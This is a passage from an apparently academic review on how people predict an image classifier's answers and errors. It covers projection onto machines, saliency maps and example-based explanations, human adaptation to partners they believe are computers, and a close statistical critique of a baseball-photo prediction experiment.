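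Someone who labelled every picture correctly and assumed the classifier would choose the same labels would predict all 50 correct answers and none of the 100 errors, and so score 33%. The 76 participants who saw only the picture and the two labels came fairly close to this pattern. They predicted 85.3% of the classifier's correct answers but only 32.5% of its errors. Overall they were right 49.8% of the time, about what they would get by tossing a coin.

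Yang and colleagues call this belief projection and give a second piece of evidence for it. Seven other people had rated how well they could tell each pair of categories apart. When a pair was familiar, such as barn and flagpole, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors than when the pair was unfamiliar, such as two breeds of terrier. They seem to have expected the classifier to do well on the pairs they could easily tell apart themselves.

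However, neither result rules out plain trust. Participants did not give their own labels, so the researchers used the true labels instead. Someone who thinks "the robot is usually right" still has to use their own judgement to decide which label is right, so they will make the same predictions as someone who thinks "the robot sees what I see". They will also do worse with terriers they can't tell apart. Both people are projecting by the definition used here, but they would need different help. Telling people how often a machine errs would correct misplaced trust, but someone who assumes the machine is like them still wouldn't know where it differs from them.

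### Teaching people what the classifier will do

To shift people's predictions, Yang and colleagues used Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses examples by calculating their effect on a simulated learner. In one of their cases, the classifier had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". A program drew two pictures of flagpoles and two of barns from the training data. It then calculated how likely a learner who had only these four examples would be to give the barn picture the classifier's label:

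P(flagpole) = f(picture | flagpoles) / [f(picture | flagpoles) + f(picture | barns)]

Here f measures how well the picture fits a pair of examples in the feature space. The program searched up to a million combinations of examples for one that raised this probability above 0.8. The simulated learner was built on the same ResNet-50 as the classifier, so the chosen examples show a resemblance in the network's features that a person might not have noticed.

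Some participants also saw saliency maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the label. The program made each map by covering the picture with 1,000 random masks in turn, recording the probability the classifier assigned to the label each time, and averaging the masks, with more weight on those that left the label likely. In the map of the barn picture, the building had less weight than the weathervane, a hint that something had gone wrong.

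The 66 people who received both the chosen examples and the maps predicted 44.0% of the errors, compared with 32.5% in the group without explanations. They predicted fewer of the correct answers, 78.9% compared with 85.3%. Their overall score was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% in the group without explanations. Predicting an error every time would have scored 67%.

Much of this gain seems to have come from participants being more suspicious of the classifier in general. With the explanation, the odds that a participant would predict a mistake were about 60% higher on pictures the classifier got wrong, but also about 55% higher on pictures it got right. Predicting more mistakes improves scores when two in three answers are mistakes. The table below shows how the scores would change if the classifier were right more often and people kept predicting its correct answers and its errors at the same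 rates.

| Classifier is right on | Score without explanation | Score with explanation | Always-right baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as tested) | 50% | 55% | 33% |
| 70% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

At these rates, the explanation stops helping once the classifier is right more than about 64% of the time. People might well become less suspicious if they worked with a better classifier and saw its results, but the experiment gave them no feedback.

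Maps helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Well-chosen examples, compared with random ones, helped people predict correct answers but had no clear effect on how well they predicted errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that examples help people better understand categories they don't know well, as with the terriers, while maps reveal when the classifier has relied on something odd.

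*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, compared maps and examples again with 160 people. Some of the 89 pictures were natural adversarial images, unaltered photographs that people recognize easily but classifiers confidently mislabel. According to the study's statistical model, a typical participant with no explanation predicted 97% of the classifier's correct answers but only 26% of its errors on the adversarial pictures. With maps, the figures were 95% and 49%, and with examples, 88% and 35%. Participants who saw both predicted the errors no better than those who saw only maps.

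So in the larger experiment, maps alone seem to offer a much better trade-off than the full explanation. At these rates, maps would improve people's overall predictions as long as the classifier's accuracy was below a threshold somewhere between 85% and 90%. Even with maps, people missed about half of the errors on adversarial pictures.

### Reading a machine's reasons as one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked how people make use of such maps. They again used 89 pictures, and the classifier was right about 30 of them. Without maps, participants expected it to be right 73% of the time. A separate set of people drew around the regions that they thought important for each label. The researchers then combined the two kinds of data to predict how people who did see the maps would respond:

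P(label | map, picture) ∝ P(label | picture) × exp(−λ(1 − s))

The first term on the right is the share of people who expected that label when they had no map. The variable s is the cosine similarity between the classifier's map and the regions people had drawn for the label, and λ is a number fitted to the data. In this model, people begin with their own view of the picture, then move toward a label to the extent that the map resembles the regions they would have drawn to explain it. In one trial, people who would otherwise have leaned toward "toaster" saw the map and correctly settled on "quill".

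The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's success on the pictures, and the formula did better than a version that ignored the maps. This is better evidence for assumed likeness than the earlier results, because trust in a machine's accuracy doesn't explain why people would judge its reasons by comparing them with their own.

It also suggests that maps are limited, because a person who uses one this way is still projecting onto the classifier, though they project their reasons rather than their answers. They will expect a mistake whenever the classifier relied on something a person would ignore. But classifiers can rely on such features and still be right, and the maps made predictions less accurate on 33 of the 89 pictures. On average, the maps raised prediction accuracy by 14 percentage points where the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about three where it was right.

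These experiments come from one research group, which used the same type of classifier each time and mostly showed people its errors. They support premise 2 for people who encounter an image classifier for the first time and get no feedback. Bos and colleagues' results suggest that a modest amount of feedback doesn't change the habit much.

### When projection is a good first guess

In the earlier X-ray example, projection beat the always-right baseline because the trainee and the classifier shared most of their mistakes. With two labels, projection and the baseline differ only on pictures that the person gets wrong. On those pictures, projection is correct if the machine is wrong too, and the baseline is correct if the machine is right. Projection therefore beats the baseline only when the machine shares more than half of the person's mistakes. If a person's mistakes are unrelated to the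 machine's, and the machine is right more than half the time, the person will predict its answers less accurately by projecting than by using the baseline.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of people and classifiers on pictures from ten categories, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Three sets of human labels were each about 82% correct, and 13 classifiers scored between 84.5% and 90%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they were trained on different people's labels or used different networks, and their mistakes differed much more from people's. This supports premise 3, and it means that experience with one classifier may help a person predict another's mistakes better than their own perception does.

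Liu and colleagues also found that the classifiers did worse on pictures that people took a long time to label or disagreed about. But people did only slightly worse than usual on pictures where the classifiers were unsure or often wrong, so much of what is hard for classifiers is easy for people.

A person can use this by projecting their difficulty with a picture onto the classifier, instead of their answer. If they hesitate over a picture, they have reason to expect that the classifier may get it wrong, whatever label they choose themselves. Finding a picture easy is weaker evidence that the classifier will succeed, because classifiers also mislabel many pictures that people label easily. Participants in the experiments may already have been doing some of this, which would help explain how those given no explanation foresaw a quarter to a third of the classifier's errors. Someone who knew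 all the true labels and projected only their own answers would have foreseen none.

Projection is thus a reasonable way to start with an unfamiliar machine, particularly on tasks that people find hard, or when there is evidence that the system responds to the same things as people do, as with VGGT and shape. It is least reliable on pictures that look obvious, where people have no doubts that would lead them to expect an error. This is a serious weakness for anyone who checks a machine's work. They are best placed to correct the errors they would not have made themselves, and they will foresee none of those if they only project their own answer.

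## How people adjust to a partner they take for a machine

People can't use projection to foresee mistakes that they wouldn't make themselves. According to Premise 4, they can foresee a machine's mistakes by taking on part of its way of judging. Much of the evidence on how readily people adapt to machines comes from psychological studies of people talking to, listening to or sharing a space with a partner they take for a machine.

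The two main accounts of how one mind predicts another come from a debate about how children learn to understand other people. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other's situation, notice what they would think there, and attribute that thought to the other. According to theory-theory, people learn general beliefs about how minds work and apply them.

A person who simulates the classifier in the lizard example looks at the picture, sees an animal, and predicts "animal" unless they correct for some difference between themselves and the program. A person who uses a theory starts from a belief such as "this program classifies by colour", notes how green the picture is, and predicts "plant" without relying on their own recognition of the lizard. Projection is simulation without correction. Machine-perspective reasoning requires a correction or a theory, and both depend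 on how accurate the person's beliefs about the machine are.

### Why corrections stop too early

Epley, Keysar and colleagues argued in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that adults combine the two methods. People start from their own view, the anchor, and adjust it in steps based on how they believe the other person differs. They stop at the first estimate that seems plausible.

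In their first experiment, 70 students read 12 short stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom saw a comedian and, depending on the version, loved or hated the show. The students then heard a phone message in which Tom told a friend, in a flat voice, how hilarious the comedian was. Some students judged whether Tom meant this sarcastically. Others predicted whether the friend, who didn't know what Tom thought of the show, would hear it as sarcastic. The correct prediction is the same in both versions because the friend hears the same message.

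Students rated Tom's own meaning on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), averaging 0.61 after the negative stories and −0.52 after the positive ones, a gap of 1.13. Their ratings of the friend's interpretation averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The students knew that the friend lacked their information, but it still affected their ratings of the friend's interpretation slightly more than half as much as their ratings of Tom's meaning.

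Correcting also takes time. When other students had three seconds to answer, they expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages after negative stories and 28% after positive ones. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, which was not a reliable difference.

Another experiment tested the stopping rule. Some participants estimated how many of 100 uninformed readers would think an email from Tom was sincere. Others gave the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible.

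| What participants had read | Average single estimate | Average plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A negative story | 61% | 59% to 73% |
| A positive story | 78% | 64% to 78% |

Both single estimates lie at the end of the range closest to the participants' own reading of the email. If people had answered with the middle of the range, the two estimates would have differed by about 5 percentage points instead of 17.

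None of these experiments involved a machine, but the same process would make a classifier's errors harder to predict. A person who clearly sees a lizard may start out certain that the program will answer "animal", then lower their confidence to 80% to allow for its oddities. If they have to name one label, they will still say "animal". With two labels, a correction changes the prediction only if it lowers the person's confidence below 50%, so people who correct too little will give the same answers as people who don't correct at all. This may partly explain why participants without explanations in Yang and colleagues' experiment foresaw only a third of the classifier's errors, even though they knew that it made some.

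People can adjust more accurately when they try harder. Epley and colleagues told students which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi, let them taste both, and asked how many people could tell the drinks apart without being told. The students' average answer was 64.8%, but it fell to 54.4% when the most accurate guess could win a $50 gift certificate. The true figure in an earlier test was 50%. However, these students knew exactly what information the other tasters lacked. A person who doesn't know how a classifier differs from them can think hard and still not know which way to adjust.

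Epley and colleagues expect people to skip this process when their own view seems irrelevant, as when loggers guess what environmentalists think. People may then rely on a stereotype, and opponents in a dispute tend to overestimate how much they differ. Similarly, someone who thinks of computers as rigid and literal-minded might wrongly expect a language model to miss a joke.

### Choosing words for a computer

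Researchers can isolate the effect of people's beliefs about a partner by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only what people think the partner is. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews a series of experiments that did this. Participants sat at a terminal and took turns with an unseen partner, naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner named. Some believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer. In fact, a program sent everyone the same scripted words.

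In one experiment, participants named an object twice, using its ordinary name, such as "bench". Each time, the screen showed that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called the same object a "seat", an acceptable name that people rarely choose. When participants next named the object, 15% of those with a "human" partner switched to the unusual name, compared with 67% of those with a "computer".

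People copy each other's words for several reasons. Reading a word makes it easier to produce, which is called priming. People may also copy a word to be polite or friendly, or because they think the partner will understand it. Priming should work equally well whatever people believe about the partner, and people have no obvious reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person. Branigan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference to a belief that computers have a limited vocabulary. If the computer has used the word "seat", people can infer that the word is in its vocabulary.

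A start-up screen could change how competent people thought a computer was. *Adaptive language behavior in HCI* (Pearson, Hu and Branigan, 2006) reports an experiment with 20 people who all thought their partner was a computer. While they waited for it to start, some saw a screen with the words "Basic version", a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review that praised the low price. Others saw "Advanced version: Professional edition", the current year and a review that praised the technology. The program then behaved identically for both groups. Participants copied the "basic" computer's words more and afterwards rated it as less competent, even though it had made no mistakes.

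Participants also held their beliefs about computers more firmly than their beliefs about people. In a similar experiment, participants at first copied more words from a partner they thought was a non-native speaker of English than from one they thought was a native speaker. The difference disappeared when the screen showed that the non-native speaker understood the participants' own words. The same feedback did not stop people from copying a "computer" in the bench experiment. So people may keep adjusting to a limitation they have seen no sign of.

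In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) again found, across five experiments with typed and spoken words, that people copied computers more than humans, and less capable computers more than capable ones. *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, however, reports that in spoken exchanges people copied computers and humans to the same extent, in both word choice and grammar. People rated a robotic voice as less competent than a more human one, but copied both equally. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* favors priming as the explanation.

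Priming and deliberate choice probably both lead people to copy a partner's language, in proportions that depend on the task. In one of the typed experiments that Branigan and colleagues review, people copied the grammar of a "computer" more than that of a "human" only when their own sentence used the same verb as their partner's. The researchers suggest that seeing the repeated verb on the screen made people aware that they had a choice. Gastaldon and Calignano (2025) report that people took longer to copy a category-level name for an object than a basic-level one, which suggests that copying an unusual name takes some effort.

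Where beliefs do matter, the copying involves a simple form of machine-perspective reasoning, because people choose a word by predicting what the computer will understand. They predict its vocabulary, not how it recognizes a bench, so they can type "seat" without seeing the object any differently.

### Writing to a chatbot

Older research found that people spoke more slowly and loudly to computers and pronounced words with exaggerated care, as some people do with foreigners. People now seem to write less carefully to language models than to other people. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares users' messages to human agents with their messages to AI assistants. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar. Both sets contained similar amounts of detail and emotion.

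This is an adjustment to a machine, but the reason for it is unclear. People may believe that a language model can make sense of a careless sentence. Or they may feel that they don't owe it good manners, which would explain the missing politeness even if they make no prediction about what the model will do.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in a large collection of real chats, users' style drifted toward the model's over a conversation, though less than the model's drifted toward theirs. Users adapted about as much as people do to each other. In the bench experiment, by contrast, people copied a "computer" far more than a "human". One explanation is that people no longer think of computers as having a small vocabulary. Another is that the studies measured different things. A person may choose the name of an object on purpose, while changes in style are mostly unconscious,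 so beliefs about the partner could matter less for style.

### Whose left?

If someone across a table asks for "the stapler on the left", they could mean their left or yours. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, used this ambiguity to study how people understand a machine's words. Participants saw a table from above on a screen, with one figure for themselves and one for their partner. A recorded voice asked for one of two identical objects, and participants dragged one to the partner. When the figures sat on opposite sides, each participant's choice showed whose viewpoint they had used.

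The first two experiments, in 2021, compared a supposed human with a supposed computer. The third, in 2022, compared two computers. The "basic" one had an old-fashioned start-up window and a crude synthetic voice, and the "modern" one had an up-to-date window and a better voice. The table shows how many participants mostly used a single viewpoint. The rest switched between the two.

| Experiment | Partner | Participants | Mostly own viewpoint | Mostly partner's viewpoint |
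|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: left and right | Human | 134 | 81% | 13% |
| | Computer | 140 | 89% | 9% |
| 2: front and back | Human | 99 | 8% | 86% |
| | Computer | 121 | 31% | 64% |
| 3: both | Basic computer | 138 | 38% | 22% |
| | Modern computer | 146 | 60% | 13% |

The choice between left/right and front/back mattered most, probably because people find it harder to work out someone else's left than their front. But in all three experiments, people used their own viewpoint more with the partner listed second in the table, and the two computers differed by 22 percentage points.

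Loy and Demberg explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort. Partners in a conversation share the work of understanding each other, and when one seems less able, the other does more. On this account, listeners thought the modern computer could consider their viewpoint when it spoke, so they didn't have to work out its viewpoint. The third experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of people's beliefs as well as the experiment with the two start-up screens, because the two computers also sounded different and participants found the basic one slightly harder to understand.

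A person can give a self-centred answer because they haven't thought about the machine at all, or because they have concluded that a capable machine will adapt to them. The second reason is a theory about the machine, even though it leads to the same answer as projection. It is therefore risky to infer from people's answers alone that they haven't considered how a machine works.

The results also reverse those of a 2011 study by Duran and colleagues, which used a similar task and found that people took their partner's viewpoint more often when they thought it was a computer. Studies of people giving directions to robots show a similar change. In a 2006 study, people almost always spoke from the robot's viewpoint, and when it faced them, some even stood up to see the room. In several later studies, people took a robot's viewpoint less often than a human's. Loy and Demberg suggest that people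 have come to expect more of computers. If so, people changed how they treated a machine because of what they had heard or experienced elsewhere, though the studies also differ in other ways.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, asked 64 students in China to describe an object's location to an imaginary partner, shown only as a label on the screen. Most students took the partner's viewpoint, and they did so as often for a "robot" as for a human "collaborator". Among students with a robot partner, those more inclined to see human traits in things such as machines or the wind took the robot's viewpoint less often (a correlation of −0.42). Xiao and colleagues suggest that these students thought the robot was more capable and left more of the work to it. This fits Loy and Demberg's account, but students' ratings of their partner's intelligence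 had no significant relation to whose viewpoint they chose, which fits it less well.

### Seeing from where a robot stands

People sometimes take another person's viewpoint when they have no reason to. A 9 on a table looks like a 6 from the opposite side. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Good to see you R2-D2* that people asked to read the number answer more slowly, and say "6" more often, when another person is on the far side, even if that person has nothing to do with the task.

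In seven studies published in 2022, Zhao and Malle found that people took a robot's viewpoint more often the more human it looked, and not at all if it had no human features. People took a humanlike robot's viewpoint even when they found it eerie or thought it obviously had no mind. Zhao and Malle's mere appearance hypothesis is that people respond to things that look human in the way they have learned to respond to other humans.

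Later experiments separated a robot's looks from its abilities more directly. In *Try to see it my way*, Wahn, Berio and colleagues (2022) found that people also keep track of which objects a robot can see. In a 2025 conference talk with the same title, Berio reported that this happened whether or not the robot was supposed to be able to perceive its surroundings. Features that don't look human but imply a human is present had the same effect.

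*People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective* (2021), however, found no such effect for humanoid robots on a screen. Hu and colleagues point out that the figure in that experiment had a head and face of a single colour, so participants could hardly tell where it was looking. They think a robot's behaviour matters more than how human it looks. To test this, they drew a black circle with one eye and two tentacles, lying on its side so that its left and right pointed up and down on the screen. The 36 participants were told to ignore the creature and press a left or right key according to the colour of a square. Their responses took about half a second, and were 5 milliseconds faster when the key matched the side of the square from the creature's viewpoint, but only if the creature both looked at squares and reached for them. In a later experiment, the effect held only when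 the creature looked first and then reached, as a person would.

Currie et al. (2024), in *More Than Meets The Eye*, suspect that appearance has mattered so much because the experiments mostly use pictures on a screen. A robot that shares a room and a task with someone gives that person more reason to consider what it can do, so beliefs about its abilities might matter more.

In all of these experiments, though, people adopted the robot's position but not its way of processing what it saw. A program that reads numbers from a camera might first rotate the picture to match the table and then read "9". People who answer "6" are imagining what a human would see from the robot's side of the table, which is closer to cognitive anthropomorphism than to reasoning like a machine. In a review of visual perspective-taking, Samuel et al. (2022) argue more broadly that the perspective taker shapes the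 view they attribute to someone else, and not the other way around.

### The machine people have in mind

People can adjust to a machine, often quickly and with no training. But most of these experiments involved no real machine. Participants dealt with a script, a recording, a label or a drawing, and formed their idea of the machine from a copyright date, a voice or a face. The experiments can show that beliefs and appearances change how people behave, but not that people who adjust are better at predicting a real system. They support only a weaker version of premise 4, in which people adopt what they suppose is a machine's way of judging.

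This kind of adjustment helps only if the person's assumption about the machine is right. Copying the word "seat" did no harm, because the program would have accepted either name. With a classifier, a wrong assumption can lead to wrong predictions. If VGGT and DINOv2 had the same modern-looking interface, a user who judged them by it would expect both to recognize a chair from an unfamiliar side, although only VGGT matched people on the test of three-dimensional shape.

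A general impression of a machine's competence, like an overall accuracy figure, also does little to help people predict which pictures it will get wrong. To pick out the lizard as a likely mistake, a person needs to know something about how the classifier measures similarity, such as which other pictures it places close to the lizard.

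## The baseball image experiment

Glasgow and colleagues asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs "baseball" or "not baseball". Some saw only the photograph being classified, while others also saw four photographs that were close to it on a map of the classifier's features. People who saw the extra photographs predicted the classifier's answers better, but their own labels became less accurate. Together, these results are the main direct evidence for cognitive mechanomorphism, though other explanations also fit them.

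### Sixty photographs

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had a collection of 9,023 photographs. Of these, 4,750 related to baseball, including pictures of games, stadiums and baseball cards. Most of the others showed sports such as soccer, basketball and lacrosse, so a field or a crowd was not enough to identify a baseball picture.

The classifier was over 90% accurate, but the researchers chose 60 photographs on which it did worse and divided them into three blocks of 20. Each block contained ten baseball photographs and ten others, and the classifier mislabelled three of each kind. The researchers also favoured photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category.

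Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Two thirds had no experience with image classifiers. Everyone received $15, and the best 35% in the final block received another $5. For each photograph, participants first said whether it was about baseball "in some way", then predicted whether the classifier would classify it that way, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 7. They could also explain their reasoning, and had to do so at least five times per block.

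After each trial, participants saw what the researchers call the "actual classification" of the image. This probably means the classifier's label rather than the true category, because the researchers mention elsewhere that participants commented before they learned the classifier's decision.

In the first block, everyone saw single photographs. In the second and third blocks, the control group still saw single photographs, while the neighbour group saw a row of four more beneath each one. The researchers varied which set of photographs came second and which came third, so a difference between those two blocks is unlikely to be due to the photographs. The first block always used the same set, so people who did better in the second block than in the first may have learned something or may have had easier photographs.

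### From 4,096 features to four neighbours

To find neighbours, the researchers first reduced each photograph's 4,096 features to two coordinates with a method called t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together on a flat map. Mohebi, Bied and Lijffijt (2026), in *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE*, set out the standard procedure, which works like this for photographs:

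1. The program measures the distance d between photograph i and every other photograph j, using all the features. It converts the distances into weights that add up to 1:

   s(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ(i)²)

Close photographs get much more weight than distant ones. If σ(i) is 1, a photograph at distance 1 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one at distance 2. The program chooses σ(i) separately for each photograph so that all of them have the same effective number of neighbours, often 30.

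2. The weight of j for i can differ from the weight of i for j, so the program averages the two and rescales them. This gives one similarity s(i,j) for each pair.

3. The program gives each photograph a position on a flat map and calculates a second similarity, q(i,j), from the distance D between positions. It is proportional to 1/(1 + D²).

4. The program moves the points around to make the two sets of similarities agree as well as possible, by reducing this sum over all pairs:

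   Σ s(i,j) log[s(i,j) / q(i,j)]

   The sum is large when photographs with similar features lie far apart on the map.

Glasgow and colleagues then measured straight-line distances on the finished map and took the four photographs closest to each target.

A flat map can't preserve every neighbourhood from a space with thousands of dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four collections of data, and t-SNE preserved local structure best. But in Mohebi and colleagues' test with 70,000 handwritten digits, only about 42% of an image's closest neighbours stayed among its closest neighbours on the map. If the baseball map was similar, on average fewer than two of the four photographs people saw would have been among the four nearest in the full feature space.

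Maps of this kind can also hide borderline cases. De Bodt and colleagues note that on a map of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one group rather than between the two. Similarly, a photograph with features of both baseball and soccer might appear in the middle of the soccer photographs, and its four neighbours would not show that it was borderline.

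The classifier's random forest worked directly from the 4,096 features, not from the map, and had learned from labelled examples which features help to identify baseball. t-SNE does not use the labels, so features that are useless for recognizing baseball can still affect which photographs it places close together. A photograph's neighbours on the map were therefore a sometimes misleading clue to the classifier's answer.

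### Predictions against the baseline

By the scoring formula given earlier, a person's score in each block is 14 + h − f, where h is the number of errors they foresaw and f is the number of false alarms. The table shows the average scores and the values of h − f they imply.

| Block | Controls: correct out of 20 | Controls: h − f | Neighbour group: correct out of 20 | Neighbour group: h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
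| 1 (no neighbours) | 12.0 | −2.0 | 12.3 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 13.4 | −0.6 | 13.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 12.8 | −1.2 | 14.3 | +0.3 |

The groups did not differ reliably in the first block. The neighbour group did slightly better in the second block and clearly better in the third, by 1.5 photographs out of 20. Showing people the neighbours therefore improved their predictions.

However, the controls scored 1.2 photographs below the always-right baseline, so the neighbour group's lead of 1.5 over the controls put it only 0.3 above that baseline. Over the last two blocks, the neighbour group averaged 28.2 correct predictions out of 40, while always expecting the classifier to be right would have scored 28. Glasgow and colleagues did not test whether the neighbour group beat this baseline. If the two groups were about the same size, the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.19 for the neighbour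 group's average in the last block. Its lead of 0.3 in that block is then about 1.6 standard errors, less than researchers usually require before they call a difference reliable.

The averages also don't show whether people became better at foreseeing errors, because Glasgow and colleagues do not report h and f separately. Suppose the controls foresaw two errors in the last block and raised 3.2 false alarms. The neighbour group could have reached its score by foreseeing the same two errors with only 1.7 false alarms, or by foreseeing 3.5 errors with 3.2 false alarms. In the first case, people would have suspected the classifier less often when it was right, but only in the second would they have become better at catching its mistakes, as someone who checks a machine's work needs to do.

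Surprisingly, the controls would have scored higher in the last block if they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them. They labelled about 98% of the photographs correctly, making about 0.4 mistakes per block of 20, so always predicting agreement would have scored at least 13.6. They scored 12.8, so they must often have predicted that the classifier would disagree with them, and more often than not they were wrong when they did. This qualifies premise 2, because people who receive feedback about a classifier's errors don't necessarily keep projecting. They may start looking for the errors without a good way of finding them, and do worse than if they had projected.

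### Counting the neighbours

To find out whether people had used the neighbours, the researchers compared the two groups' predictions for each photograph and calculated the share of its four neighbours that matched the classifier's answer. If the classifier's answer was "baseball" and three of the neighbours were baseball photographs, the share was 0.75. The neighbour group generally did better than the controls where this share was high and worse where it was low.

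This is good evidence that people used the neighbours, but a simple rule could produce the same pattern. A person could count how many neighbours showed baseball and predict the majority answer, without knowing why the classifier treated the photographs as similar. Their score would be the number of photographs on which the majority matched the classifier's answer. Glasgow and colleagues do not report that number, so we can't tell whether participants did better or worse than they would have by counting.

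The benefit also depends on the photographs, which the researchers chose partly for their mix of neighbours. If the neighbours had matched the classifier's answers more often, the gain would probably have been larger. The difference of 1.5 photographs is therefore a poor estimate of how much neighbours would help with a random sample of the classifier's answers.

Neighbours were present on every trial of the last two blocks, so people may have predicted better because they had learned how the classifier worked or because each trial came with a clue. There was no later block without neighbours, in which people would have kept their advantage only if their mental model had become more accurate.

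### Confidence and comments

People who saw neighbours were slightly less confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the controls. Glasgow and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test treated all 5,960 ratings from the last two blocks as independent. The ratings came from only 149 people, who gave 40 each, and some people tend to give high ratings whatever they see. A difference of 0.14 could therefore easily be due to chance.

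In both groups, people were more often right when they felt more confident, but the relationship was weak. Each additional point of confidence raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 13%. At that rate, someone who is right 60% of the time at the lowest confidence would be right about 75% of the time at the highest. At the same level of confidence, controls were less accurate than people who saw neighbours.

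The comments give some idea of people's mental models. The researchers drew up 46 tags to code them, for things such as equipment, venues and blurriness. Participants wrote nearly 100,000 words, too many to code in full, so the researchers concentrated on people who had done especially well or badly in the last block. One of the worse predictors wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." One of the better predictors had expected the classifier to be good at recognizing bats and gloves, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more.

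The first of these comments looks like machine-perspective reasoning, since it describes what the classifier relies on and how the writer's view of that changed. But nobody checked whether the classifier relied on fields and uniforms. The researchers could have tested this by showing it baseball players in ordinary clothes, or an empty baseball field, and asking participants to predict the results. It is also hard to judge the value of such theories from people selected for their scores. Some of the worse predictors may have had equally sensible theories that happened to fail on these photographs.

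Another comment was that a soccer ball is much larger than any ball normally seen in a baseball picture. Glasgow and colleagues cite this as an example of a sophisticated mental model. The ball's size is a good reason for a person to decide that the picture doesn't show baseball, but it would help to predict the classifier only if the classifier's features captured it. Without evidence that they did, the comment could equally be an example of cognitive anthropomorphism.

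Once the neighbours appeared, people who saw them also commented more than controls on the classifier and on what might be useful to it. Controls wrote more about equipment and uniforms, or said that a picture was clearly baseball. The neighbours probably caused the change, because the groups had not differed in how much they discussed the classifier in the first block. Seeing the neighbours seems to have led people to look for a pattern across photographs, as someone trying to understand the classifier would, though they may not have found the right one.

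All participants commented most often on the non-baseball photographs that the classifier wrongly labelled "baseball", writing comments on 70% of those trials, compared with 53% to 61% for the other kinds of photograph. They wrote the comments before they knew the classifier's answer, so perhaps something about these photographs already seemed odd to them, even if they couldn't turn that impression into a correct prediction.

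### The photographs people got wrong

Before the neighbours appeared, the neighbour group labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. With neighbours in view, the group's accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the controls stayed at about 98%. In the last block, people who saw neighbours mislabelled about 1.3 out of 20 photographs on average, compared with about 0.4 for controls.

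Two photographs account for about a third of the neighbour group's additional mistakes across the 40 photographs in the last two blocks. Glasgow and colleagues show both photographs, which 99% of the controls labelled correctly. In the neighbour group, only 73% labelled one correctly and 56% the other. Accuracy on the rest fell by an average of three or four percentage points. With so few photographs, another selection might have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

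Glasgow and colleagues add in their published abstract that people's labels got worse particularly when the neighbours included photographs from the wrong category. People were therefore probably not just distracted by having five pictures to look at, since distraction should cause mistakes whatever the neighbours show.

It doesn't establish judgement shift, however. If the classifier labelled a soccer photograph correctly, someone who calls it "baseball" because of its neighbours has moved away from the classifier's answer. Glasgow and colleagues do not report how often people's mistakes coincided with the classifier's.

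Participants gave their own label before predicting the classifier's, but they could already see the neighbours. A participant's wrong label could therefore come from seeing the neighbours, from what they had learned about the classifier on earlier trials, or from thinking ahead to their upcoming prediction.

It is also unclear how the changed labels relate to the better predictions. If people in the neighbour group had always predicted their own label in the last block, their 1.3 mistakes would have given them a score between 12.7, if the classifier was right about all the photographs they mislabelled, and 15.3, if it was wrong about all of them. Their actual score was 14.3, so projection from altered labels could in principle explain the whole score, without anyone reasoning about how the classifier worked. Participants sometimes predicted that the classifier would disagree with them, so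 they didn't always project, but projection may have contributed.

Alternatively, the people who predicted the classifier best may have kept their own labels intact, while the neighbours misled others on both questions. Glasgow and colleagues report no analysis of whether the people whose labels changed also predicted better, and they didn't tell any group to think like the classifier. The experiment shows that the same display improved one kind of answer and worsened another, but it doesn't show that either change led to the other.

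### Three explanations without a change of thinking

People's labels might have changed because the neighbouring photographs altered how the target photograph looked. Alwis and Haberman (2020), in *Emotional judgments of scenes are influenced by unintentional averaging*, showed that surrounding pictures can have such an effect when no machine is involved. Fifty students rated how positive or negative single pictures were, from −5 to 5. They then saw the pictures in sets of four and rated one picture in each set again. Among pictures first rated exactly 3 or −3, the new rating moved toward the average rating of the other three pictures 73% of the time, compared with the 45% expected by chance.

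These shifts were about a tenth of a point. A shift that small could change a person's answer about a photograph that was already hard to classify. It is a less convincing explanation for the mistakes on the two photographs that people got wrong most often, because nearly all the controls labelled them correctly and so presumably found them easy.

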